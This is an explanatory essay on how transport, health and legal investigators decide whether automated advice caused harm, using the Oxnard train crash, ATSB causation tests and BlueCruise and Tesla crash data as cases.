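# How accident investigators assign causation when automated advice shaped a human decision

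## Automated advice and the bodies that investigate it

Before dawn on 24 February 2015, a truck driver navigating with Google Maps in Oxnard, California, turned right onto a railway track instead of the road 57 feet beyond it. The truck got stuck, and about twelve minutes later a commuter train hit it, killing the train's engineer and injuring 32 other people on board.

Automated advice is a recommendation, calculation, classification or warning that a machine produces and leaves to a person to act on. Examples include the directions on the Oxnard driver's phone, a drug-allergy alert on a hospital screen, a bank model's estimate of what a trading position could lose, and a cockpit instruction to climb. The decider is the person with the authority to accept, reject or ignore the advice. When harm follows, investigators have to work out what the advice and the decider each contributed. The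 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, did this for the Oxnard crash in *Train and Truck Crash on Railroad Right-of-Way and Subsequent Fire* (2016), using phone data, company records and the driver's interview with police.

### Advice and action

Some automation, such as an autopilot holding altitude or a trading program placing its own orders, acts without anyone having to agree first. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) similarly divide the outputs of AI systems into decisions (which include classifications, predictions and recommendations), physical actions, and omissions, where the system produces nothing.

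Advice can do harm only through a person's decision, so investigators have to find out whether that person saw the advice, understood it and relied on it. Those questions don't apply when a machine moves the controls itself. Investigators then examine how engineers designed the system and who should have been supervising it.

Partly automated driving combines automated action with automated advice. On the scale that the engineering body SAE International publishes, a Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. The steering is action, since nobody accepts or rejects each movement of the wheel, but the signal to take over is advice, since it is a warning that a person has to act on. A single crash can involve both, and the driver's authority to intervene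 may be of little practical use. Porter and colleagues cite safely taking control of an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds as an example of a task too demanding to impose fairly on anyone.

### Four situations

Cases of harm after automated advice fall into four broad situations, and each calls for different evidence.

- Wrong advice followed. In 2008 trains hit two cars in Mount Kisco, New York, after navigation devices had guided the drivers onto the tracks. An investigator needs to know why the output was wrong and whether the decider had any reason to notice.
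- Correct advice rejected or missed. A doctor dismisses an accurate allergy alert, or never takes it in because the same screen has shown dozens of irrelevant ones that morning. Dismissing a warning is an override, a decision for which the doctor may have had reasons. A doctor who missed the alert made no decision about it at all.
- Two sources of advice in conflict. An air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb. Here it matters which source the rules ranked higher, and whether the pilot had learned that ranking.
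- A system that stayed silent. No warning came where one would have helped. The log holds no output to examine, so the investigator has to establish what the designers built the system to detect and what data it had.

The Oxnard crash is hard to classify. The driver told police that he had meant to turn at East Fifth Street and turned too soon, which suggests that the route was correct and that he followed it badly. But the application held no data on railway crossings, so although it had not malfunctioned, it gave no sign of the one just before the turn. Google agreed to add the federal government's crossing data only in June 2015, four months after the crash. The driver also carried paper directions in Spanish from his employer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they conflicted with the application's.

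It is also uncertain whether the driver relied on the phone. The application was supplying information up to the time of the crash, but he declined to speak to the NTSB's investigators, who wrote only that he had possibly relied on it. Engadget's *Navigation apps still lack railroad safety info the NTSB requested* (2019) was less careful, describing him as "following Google Maps" onto the tracks.

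### Safety investigators

A safety investigation exists to prevent accidents, and its mandate bars it from assigning blame or liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, makes prevention the sole objective in its international standards for accident investigation, *Annex 13* (2024). The country where the accident happened runs the inquiry or delegates it. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the countries where the aircraft is registered and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based may each appoint a representative to take part. These representatives add technical knowledge of the aircraft's systems, but the findings could harm their governments' interests. In March 2026, after some countries had ended inquiries early or handed them to other organisations, ICAO adopted an amendment on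 conflicts of interest. It encourages a state with a conflict to delegate the investigation or invite outside observers, and it takes effect in November 2028.

The NTSB investigates road and railway accidents as well as aircraft accidents, and it ends each investigation with a formal statement of probable cause. For Oxnard, the probable cause was the driver "mistakenly turning onto the railroad right-of-way" because of acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area. The statement does not mention the navigation application. The NTSB also concluded that crossing information on the phone would have made the wrong turn less likely, and it asked fourteen organisations, including Google and Apple, to add such data to their applications. These positions are consistent because an agency concerned with prevention addresses whoever can change something, whether or not they made the mistake.

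The NTSB cannot force recipients to act on its recommendations. Engadget reported that nearly three years after the request, Google, Apple and Microsoft had still not added the crossings. OpenStreetMap US, a mapping organisation, had received the same request, and its volunteers had been updating the crossings on their map since 2017. The NTSB (2023) closed its recommendation to OpenStreetMap US as acceptable.

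The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) works under similar limits in aviation, shipping and rail. It explains that people would stop volunteering safety information if its investigators looked for someone to blame. Police and regulators pursue discipline or prosecution separately. The bureau goes further than the NTSB in protecting individuals from the effects of a report. The ATSB's *About investigation reports* states that the bureau identifies most organisations involved, never names individuals, and has used gender-neutral language since 2020 so that readers cannot work out who the people involved are.

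Readers can take a no-blame finding as blame. The NTSB's brief on Oxnard ends with a notice that the agency does not assign fault, but a month later the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Tired truck driver blamed for 2015 Metrolink derailment near Oxnard* (2016). The problem is partly vocabulary. Young (2024), in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, advises investigators to describe actions and decisions in factual terms and to avoid words such as "error", which specialists use neutrally but everyone else hears as a judgement. Young also treats a front-line mistake as the starting point for finding out what made it likely. The Oxnard brief covers the fatigue and missing data behind the mistake, but the sentence people repeat is its one-sentence probable cause, which still has the driver as its subject.

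### Health investigators, coroners and financial regulators

England has a health counterpart, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). According to Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026), its founders modelled it on the UK's air accident investigators. It keeps its evidence confidential and has no power to regulate or penalise hospitals. In May 2026 the government proposed to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission, a regulator that does penalise them. HSSIB (2026) responded that its investigations had to stay separate from regulation to keep the trust of patients, families and staff. The government has since changed its mind, and its latest proposals preserve HSSIB's current legal status (Department of Health and Social Care, *Health Bill*, 2026, fact sheet updated on 22 October).

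In England and Wales, a coroner investigating a death must establish who died, and when, where and how. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits any conclusion that appears to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. A coroner can still find that a nurse ignored an alarm, and can write to a hospital or a software supplier to press for changes to prevent further deaths.

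Financial regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission in the United States and the Financial Conduct Authority in the United Kingdom, do assign blame. They investigate to enforce rules, and they can fine a firm or seek to bar a person from the industry. They punish the breach of a rule, which is not quite the same as causing a loss. A firm with weak controls over its trading software may be fined even if it lost only its own money.

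### Courts and the bar on NTSB reports

Civil courts decide who must pay compensation. In a negligence claim, the usual route in English-speaking countries, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. Many courts then divide the loss into percentage shares. Criminal courts decide punishment. The Oxnard driver pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count of vehicular manslaughter, and Associated Press' *Arizona man sentenced to month in jail for fatal train crash* (2019) gives the sentence as 30 days in jail and three years' probation.

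A passenger suing over such a crash cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence. Under title 49, section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code, "no part of a report of the Board" may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter that the report mentions. The section does not mention criminal trials. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 already contained a version of the rule.

The bar covers only one of the two kinds of accident report the NTSB produces. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes a Board accident report as the one containing the agency's determinations, including probable cause, and the statute bars this report from evidence. A factual accident report contains the results of the investigator's own work, and litigants may use it. So an Oxnard passenger could have shown a jury an investigator's factual record of the phone data, but not the NTSB's conclusion that crossing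 information would have made the wrong turn less likely. To make that argument, the passenger would have needed an expert who reached the same view independently, because a court may exclude testimony that relies on the agency's reasoning. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a federal court in Washington state struck out the NTSB's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it.

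When an accident involves automated advice, a court can hear evidence of what the machine displayed and when, but not the investigators' official opinion on what difference it made.

### Four senses of responsibility

These bodies can all ask who was responsible but mean different things by "responsible". Porter and colleagues, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish four senses of the word, and Oxnard can illustrate all of them.

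Something is causally responsible for an event if it was a cause, even if it wasn't the main one. The driver's turn was clearly a cause. The missing crossing data may also have been one, but the NTSB found only that including the data would have made the turn less likely, and whether that is enough depends on the test of causation.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The driver had to keep his truck on the road. His employers had to enforce the federal limits of 11 hours' driving and 14 hours on duty, but had not realised that the limits applied to vehicles like his. The driver had been on duty for almost 24 hours. Software can have tasks but not legal or moral duties, and warning of railway crossings was not yet one of the application's tasks.

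Legal responsibility means liability to be punished or to pay compensation. The driver's guilty plea settled his criminal liability. The company that makes an application can be liable, but the application itself cannot, because it is not a legal person.

Moral responsibility has stricter conditions. The person must have caused the event, acted voluntarily and without duress, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty. The driver was exhausted, in the dark and on an unfamiliar road, so his turn meets these conditions poorly, but his earlier choice to keep driving through the night meets them better. His failure to raise the alarm in the twelve minutes before the train came has to be judged separately (he told police that he had tried to call 911 but panicked). Porter and colleagues insist on being this precise about what someone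 is responsible for.

Without it, they argue, blame shifts to the person nearest the harm, who becomes what they call a "liability sink". Their example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she was the only one held legally liable. Uber settled with the family out of court, prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, and earlier failings, such as a poor safety culture, drew less attention.

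The opposite mistake is to avoid discussing causes altogether. NHS England has advised people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that nobody can explain how a patient came to harm without talking about causes, and that calling someone's action a cause does not mean blaming them for it.

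## How investigators decide that something was a cause

Most investigators start by asking whether the harm would have happened if one factor had been absent and the rest unchanged. This is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test. If a nurse would have given the same overdose whatever the screen showed, the screen made no difference. Nobody can rerun the accident without the factor, and people's decisions are harder to predict than how machinery behaves. An agency therefore has to decide what evidence counts and how sure its investigators must be.

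Few agencies publish the method they use to decide that something was a cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau does, and Michael Walker and Kym Bills explain it in the bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). They thought that investigators at most agencies relied mainly on experience and intuition, and did much of their analysis while writing the report.

The ATSB mostly avoids the word "cause" because of its link with legal liability, and looks for contributing factors instead. By the definition in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed if, without it, one of these would probably not have come about:

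- the accident
- harm as serious as the harm that followed
- another contributing factor.

The factor must also increase risk. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. A punctual train would have missed the bus, but lateness isn't dangerous in itself, so the ATSB leaves it out. It also leaves out risky acts that have no meaningful connection with the accident. Its example is a crew that takes off in a stronger crosswind than company rules allow and hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. If the crew had obeyed the rule, there would have been no collision, but the wind had nothing to do with the collision. Both factors pass the counterfactual test, so investigators have to use judgement to exclude them.

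### The tests for existence and influence

An investigator first tests whether the proposed factor existed, and the ATSB's guidance lists ten things to consider in doing so. Direct evidence is best, but some conditions, such as fatigue, leave little of it, so the investigator looks for symptoms, such as yawning, and sources, such as a short night's sleep. The absence of expected symptoms is also evidence. If nobody in a cabin was coughing, for example, it is less likely that toxic fumes had filled it.

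The guidance warns against circular reasoning. An investigator can't infer poor training only from a worker's lack of knowledge, and then infer the lack of knowledge only from the poor training. Investigators can make the same mistake with automated advice if they infer overreliance only from the fact that a pilot followed bad advice, and then use overreliance to explain why the pilot followed it.

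If the factor existed, the investigator tests whether it had an influence. Timing can rule a factor out. A train driver who brakes within half a second of a fault light is very unlikely to be reacting to the light unless they were expecting it. The type of error also helps, because distraction commonly leads to slips and lapses, but investigators need more evidence to show that distraction led someone to break a rule on purpose. They must also state their assumptions. An ambiguous procedure can have misled a maintenance worker only if the worker knew about it and was trying to follow it. Likewise, advice can mislead only someone who paid attention to it. The last of the thirteen criteria is the counterfactual question.

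The missing railway-crossing data at Oxnard passes the test of existence, but its influence is harder to establish. For a warning to have made a difference, the driver would have had to be relying on the phone at that moment and to have heeded the warning despite being exhausted. The NTSB's "less likely" is also a weaker claim than "probably would not have happened", so it doesn't settle whether the missing data would have passed the ATSB's test of influence.

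Investigators record their reasoning in an evidence table. Its columns list the items of evidence, the strengths and weaknesses of each, and whether each supports or opposes the finding. Investigators must include all the evidence against the finding, and they treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is good enough. The final report omits the tables, so outsiders see only the argument built from them.

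A factor that existed but fails the influence test may still appear in the report as an "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB cautions that this label often means only that there was too little evidence to decide. The label therefore doesn't establish that the factor did no harm.

### The 66% threshold

The ATSB uses "probably" to mean a likelihood of more than 66%. It first set the figure at 75%, then changed it in early 2007 to match the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition of "likely". The threshold falls between the balance of probabilities (more than 50%), which Australian civil courts and coroners use, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require. The ATSB chose this compromise because it expected a very high standard to leave it with few findings about organisations, and a low one to produce findings that many people would regard as weak.

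An invented example shows how this could matter for automated advice. Suppose deciders make a certain mistake in 10% of cases when they work unaided, and in 25% of cases after wrong advice. Of every 100 cases with wrong advice, 25 end in the mistake, and 10 of those would have done so anyway. For any one of the 25, taken at random, the probability that the mistake would not have happened without the wrong advice is

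(25 − 10) / 25 = 60%.

This figure, the excess share, meets the civil standard (the balance of probabilities) but not the ATSB's threshold. In general, wrong advice has to more than double the error rate to meet the civil standard and roughly triple it to meet the ATSB's.

The calculation assumes that the two sets of cases are comparable. They may not be, because a system may tend to err on the same hard cases that people get wrong. If people would have erred in 15% of those cases without advice, the excess share falls to (25 − 15) / 25 = 40%, and the advice fails both standards.

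The 60% figure also assumes that wrong advice never prevents a mistake. But an absurd recommendation might sometimes prevent one by making a tired doctor look again. If wrong advice prevented 2 of the 10 mistakes that deciders would have made unaided, only 8 of the 25 mistakes made with the advice would have happened anyway. The advice would then account for 17 of the 25, or 68%, which meets the ATSB's threshold. So if the cases are comparable, 60% is a minimum, and the true figure could be anything up to 100%.

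A high excess share alone would not satisfy the ATSB, because the bureau doesn't base findings only on how often a type of factor contributes to such accidents. It applied this rule after an airliner crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland in May 2005, killing all 15 people on board. With no usable cockpit voice recording, the ATSB decided it had too little evidence to say that poor teamwork between the pilots contributed, though many experts might have thought it probably did. An excess share likewise describes deciders in general, so a log showing that this particular decider never opened the advice would outweigh it completely.

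### Judging each link or the whole chain

The third part of the ATSB's definition, under which a factor can contribute to another contributing factor, lets investigators judge each link in a chain of causes separately. In one of the ATSB's examples, a shift roster leaves a ship's first mate tired, the mate makes a mistake, and the ship runs aground. A coroner or a civil court would ask whether the ship would have run aground under a different roster, which the ATSB calls judging relative to the occurrence. The ATSB instead asks whether a different roster would probably have left the mate less tired, and then whether a rested mate would probably have acted differently.

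The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In a second invented example, a hospital postpones an update to its dosing software, the software recommends too much of a drug, and a nurse gives that dose. Investigators think it 70% likely that the update would have corrected the recommendation, and 70% likely that the nurse would have given the right dose if the software had recommended it. Each link passes the 66% threshold, so investigators using the ATSB's method would count the postponement as a contributing factor. But if the two links are independent and the postponement could not have affected the dose in any other way, the probability that the update would have prevented the overdose is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so a coroner could not find that the postponement caused it.

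If the steps in the chain are not independent, the figure for the whole chain could be anywhere between 40% and 70%. The figure would change again if the update could have prevented the overdose in a second way, for instance by also adding an alert for high doses.

The ATSB acknowledges that a chain of causes can be less certain than each of its links. It calculates that two links that are each 67% likely may leave the whole chain at only 45%, while two links at 90% would give 81%. When the chain is weak, the ATSB accepts that it can say only that the accident "may" not have happened without the first factor.

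It accepts the weakness because it would otherwise miss factors such as a regulator's inspections or a company's way of writing procedures. Changing these can prevent many accidents, but they lie furthest from any single accident and are the hardest to connect with it. An agency that judges every factor directly against the crash will tend to list only a pilot's actions and a broken part. Investigators who work link by link still have to choose a standard of proof for each link. Andrew Hopkins, who has studied industrial disasters, requires only that each link be more likely than not, and traces accidents to high levels of management. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin requires near certainty and, according to the ATSB, has found few factors at those levels.

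People easily misread link-by-link findings. The ATSB's report on Lockhart River found that the design of the regulator's oversight had contributed to the failure of the regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), to detect problems in the airline's safety management. Several further links connected those problems to the pilots' actions. CASA's head responded that he did not accept that CASA had "caused the errors on the flight deck", which the ATSB had not claimed. CASA later agreed that the link-by-link approach suits prevention, but doubted that anyone could explain such a complex chain in a one-page press release.

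### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB judges factors against the whole accident and also ranks them. A typical statement gives the probable cause, often with the reason behind it in a phrase beginning "due to" or "because of", and then lists contributing factors. In the NTSB's 2019 statement on the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

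The ATSB would put every factor that passed its tests into a single list. Agencies that use both "cause" and "contributing factor" generally use the second term for something less closely connected with the accident. The ATSB argues that such a ranking depends on what the person ranking wants to know. If closeness to the crash decides the order, the pilot or driver will usually come first. Companies with money or reputations at stake will argue for whatever order suits them. The ATSB does rank factors, but by the risk they pose to future journeys, and an investigation may find a serious danger that played no part in the accident.

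It is also unclear how sure the NTSB has to be. A 2000 review by the research organisation RAND, which the ATSB quotes, reported that the agency's manual defined probable cause as whatever "most probably caused the accident to occur". RAND found that, in practice, people demanded more certainty when an accident attracted more attention, sometimes as much as a criminal court would. It also found that lawyers on all sides used the probable-cause statement as a guide to whom to sue, even though they could not put it before a jury. These observations are old, and the ATSB cites them to defend its own method. But anyone can read the Uber statement, which ranks the person in the driver's seat above the company that designed the test.

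### Objections to the ATSB's method

At the Lockhart River inquest in 2007, CASA argued that the 66% threshold was too low to identify the causes of an accident reliably. Its lawyers also accused the ATSB of an unintentional bias towards finding fault with organisations (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Defensible Analysis*). Queensland's State Coroner rejected the accusation of bias and commended the ATSB for attempting a scientific approach, but he had objections of his own.

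He doubted that anyone could gauge a deduction about human behaviour so precisely. A scale that works for physical measurements, he wrote, may have no application to "the vagaries of human behaviour". He also saw no good reason to require the same certainty for every finding. Australian courts follow a principle from the case of *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, under which a more serious or more improbable allegation needs stronger evidence.

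The ATSB replied that it had never meant 66% as a measurement, only as a rough guide to where "probably" lies between "more likely than not" and "certain". It added that any standard of proof, including the coroner's own, requires some estimate of probability. This is a fair answer, but the ATSB concedes much of the coroner's point. It had itself said that moving the threshold from 75% to 66% made little practical difference because investigators could not estimate likelihoods reliably enough. A finding that depends on a likelihood being 68% rather than 60%, as in the first invented example, therefore deserves little confidence.

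The ATSB replied to CASA that a stricter standard would uncover fewer fixable dangers, and that contributing factors were never meant to be causes in the legal sense.

The ATSB said it already takes extra care over grave matters such as sabotage or suicide, but it gave several reasons for not fully adopting the Briginshaw principle, under which more serious findings need stronger evidence. Its reports name no individuals, and the law bars their use in civil and criminal proceedings, so its findings do less damage than a court's. Varying the standard of proof would also distort its statistics. If two pilots made the same mistake and only one of the flights ended in deaths, investigators would need stronger evidence to list the mistake in the fatal case. They would also need stronger evidence for a deliberate breach of procedure than for an inadvertent error. In cases involving automated advice,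 it would therefore be harder to find that a deliberate override contributed than that a missed warning did, even if both had the same effect.

An Australian Senate committee later criticised the ATSB for almost the opposite of what CASA had complained about. In November 2009, a Pel-Air air ambulance jet ditched in the sea near Norfolk Island after the weather deteriorated during the flight. All six people on board survived. The ATSB's report, which took almost three years, identified three contributing factors, all of them actions by individuals. In *The ATSB investigation and methodology*, a chapter of its 2013 report, the committee objected that the ATSB had included almost no analysis of Pel-Air or CASA. CASA's own reviews had found serious deficiencies in both.

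Martin Dolan, the ATSB's chief commissioner, said investigators start with the facts of the accident and work up towards the organisation as far as the evidence supports, without assuming at the outset that something was wrong at the top. He acknowledged the deficiencies at Pel-Air and CASA, but said nothing had shown that they were contributing factors. The committee thought that starting with an incomplete set of facts biased the method towards blaming individuals, and wanted investigators to consider every level in every case.

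The committee also criticised how the ATSB rates future risk, though it did not attack the 66% threshold. In Parliament of Australia's *The ATSB's accident investigation processes*, it pointed out that the bureau's severity scale would have rated the consequences as no worse than "moderate" even if all six people had died. It recommended that the ATSB stop forecasting the probability of future events and concentrate on what had allowed this accident to happen. Dolan replied that the bureau used the scale to judge how dangerous a problem would be in future, not to weigh evidence about the past. In its *Committee Report into Aviation Accident Investigations* (2014), the Australian Government supported the recommendation in principle but insisted that the ATSB already established the facts and the contributing factors before it considered future risk.

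Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) then examined the ATSB's work at the bureau's request. According to the TSB's *Independent review of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation methodologies and processes* (2014), the method was sound, but investigators had applied it badly in the Norfolk Island investigation. Because of an early misunderstanding about the roles of CASA and the ATSB that was never cleared up, they collected too little information from Pel-Air to know whether the planning failures on that flight were common in the company. Three internal reviewers raised concerns about the draft, many of which went unanswered. Two other ATSB investigations, where teams had used the analysis tools properly, were easier to defend. So the committee was right that the report neglected the organisations, but the fault lay more in the missing data than in the tests for influence,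 because investigators can't use those tests to identify a factor without evidence about it.

### When either of two faults would have been enough

The counterfactual test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause an accident, and better evidence can't fix this. In a third invented example, a railway dispatcher clears a train to proceed if either of two independent systems shows the track ahead as empty. One day both systems wrongly show it as empty, and the train hits a stationary wagon. If either system had been right, the dispatcher would still have cleared the train because of the other. By this test, neither fault caused the collision, although together they plainly did.

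The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test for such cases. The investigator looks for a set of conditions that were all present and were together enough to bring about the harm, rather than removing one factor from everything that happened. A factor is a cause if the set would not have been enough without it. Here one such set consists of the first system's false reading, the dispatcher's rule, the approaching train and the wagon on the track. Without the false reading, the other conditions in the set would not have been enough for a collision, so the first system's fault was a cause. A matching set containing the second system's fault shows that it was also a cause.

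The ATSB notes that the NESS test is more complicated than the counterfactual test, leaves some problems unsolved and is not widely used. It also suggests that the flaw in the counterfactual test is mainly a problem for lawyers, who have to hold somebody responsible. The counterfactual test is still useful for prevention, because it correctly shows that repairing only one system would not have stopped the train. But an investigator who concluded from this that neither system needed repair would be making a dangerous mistake.

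Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), went further and gave each cause a score. They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If that number is k, the cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the railway example, the collision would depend on the first system only if the second were right. That is one change, so k is 1 and each fault scores 1/2.

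If the dispatcher had cleared trains only when both systems showed an empty track, a correct reading from either one would have prevented the collision, so k would be 0 and each fault would score 1, for a total of 2. In a unanimous vote of eleven people, five voters would have to switch sides before any other single vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6 and the total is 11/6. Because the scores need not add up to 1, a degree of responsibility is not a percentage of the blame, and a court that has to divide a loss into shares adding up to 100% needs some other rule.

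Chockler and Halpern used structural causal models, in which an equation for each variable describes how it depends on the others. A simple model of a medical error might include the patient's condition, the software's recommendation, the doctor's decision and the outcome. The investigator works out what would have happened with different advice by changing the recommendation and recalculating everything that depends on it.

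In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Yahang Qi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Zhijing Jin apply such models to people working with AI. They argue that existing scoring methods put too much blame on whoever contributed most to the outcome. Their framework also considers what each party should have been expected to know. A doctor who could not have known that a recommendation was wrong would bear less responsibility than one who should have noticed, even if both followed it and their patients came to the same harm. Safety investigators could use the causal part of such a model without assigning blame. They would still need an equation for how the person making the decision would have responded to different advice, based on evidence about that person as well as the machine.

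## Establishing what was advised and whether it was relied on

To determine whether advice influenced a decision, an investigator has to establish what the system put out, what reached the person making the decision, whether that person noticed it, and whether it changed what they did. There is usually less evidence at each step, because computers often log their own output but cannot log a person's reasons.

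The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 that left unusually detailed recordings. Each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, at more than 70 mph at night. On 24 February, in San Antonio, Texas, one hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, in a work zone in Philadelphia, another hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both of those drivers died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved in either crash.

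Besides steering, the car gives two kinds of warning. A forward collision warning alerts the driver to a hazard ahead. A distraction alert comes on when a camera on the steering column detects that the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds.

### What the system put out

Investigators usually rely on recorders and logs, which mislead mostly when data is missing. In the Fords, one module recorded the driver's gaze for the last five seconds, and the BlueCruise module was meant to record what the car had detected in the last two. The cars also sent some data, known as telematics, wirelessly to Ford. This data shows that the San Antonio driver received distraction alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before.

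Collision warnings are harder to establish. In Philadelphia the car registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 when automatic braking needed 5. It requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio the BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found out why the data was missing. No other component recorded collision warnings, so nobody can tell whether one sounded. The report nevertheless states that the warning system began to engage only in Philadelphia.

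Some settings left no record in either car. One was Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, an optional feature that keeps the car's speed within a chosen margin of the speed limit, up to 20 mph above it. The Philadelphia driver was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The feature would have capped the speed at 65, so the NTSB inferred that it was off. This assumes that the car's camera had read the 45 mph signs, because the car's map still listed the limit as 55, which would have allowed 75. The signs were clear and the camera takes precedence over the map, so the inference is probably right. If it is wrong, requiring drivers to use the feature would not have slowed this car.

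Investigators also needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data with a special tool from a supplier. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on. American rules do not require cars to record anything about Level 2 systems, whereas the European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

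### When a driver says the system was on

Without such data, investigators have to rely on the driver's account. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. According to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system. But data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026).

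Here "override" means the driver took control from the software, not that he rejected its advice. He may have been sincere in saying the system was on, since he had switched it on, but his foot controlled the speed. Saying the system was off is also misleading. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI had said the system "wasn't engaged", although the post the article quoted said the driver had overridden it. An investigator therefore has to ask which functions the software was controlling at each moment.

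The pedal data support Tesla's account, which the company had published four days after the crash, according to the local news site Covering Katy. But they do not show why the driver pressed the pedal, because a deliberate push and a foot on the wrong pedal can leave the same record.

### What reached the driver

A log of what a system generated may not show what it displayed. The BlueCruise module records that the car requested a collision warning, but not whether the screen and speaker delivered it. Similarly, a hospital's log may show that the software produced an allergy alert, but not that another window covered it. Investigators can look for a screenshot or run the same software on a similar machine, although an update since the accident may have changed the display.

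The distraction alerts in the telematics are also ambiguous. If a Ford driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car normally chimes and shows a message. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the car shows only the message at first and adds the chime three seconds later. Telematics recorded the first chime in both crashes but not which sequence led to it, so the driver could have been looking away for five seconds or eight before each chime.

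About two weeks after the crash, the San Antonio driver told Ford's staff that he did not recall any alerts, although the car had logged two. He may have forgotten them, not noticed them, or wanted to protect himself. He later declined, through his lawyer, to speak to the NTSB. Because he did not recall the logged alerts, his account is also poor evidence that no collision warning sounded.

### Whether the driver noticed

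Gaze data come closest to showing attention directly. In San Antonio the camera tracked the driver's eyes between the road and the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at:

- the screen for 1.4 seconds
- the road for 0.4
- the screen for 1.6
- the road for 0.4
- the screen for 1.0
- the road for 0.2, until impact.

He watched the road for one second out of five, though he had told Ford's staff that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". An earlier passage in the report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that seems to be his longest single glance.

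Gaze data show the driver looking at the screen two seconds before impact. In a still image from that moment, his head was on or near the headrest, his left eye appeared closed and his right eye was partly open, as if he were falling asleep, but he may only have been looking down at the screen. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

A driver can also look at a hazard without noticing it. In a 2019 experiment cited by the NTSB, Wolfe and colleagues showed people brief clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to reach 80% accuracy, and older ones about 0.45. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1% of scenes in 2022, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. The San Antonio driver's glances might have been long enough for someone expecting a hazard to notice it, but he was on a nearly empty motorway at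 9.48 p.m. and probably wasn't expecting one.

Horrey and Wickens used a driving simulator to test the effect of looking away from the road. A rare hazard appeared just after the driver looked back, about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had glanced inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen exceeded 1.6 seconds, so no single one stands out as dangerous. The danger came from returning to the screen repeatedly before he had taken in the road.

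### What the monitoring camera missed

The Ford's monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset its timer, so a driver could look elsewhere for most of a journey without setting off an alert. The NTSB concluded that the man had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It reached that total by adding the final four seconds he spent looking away to the five to eight seconds that had triggered each of the two earlier alerts.

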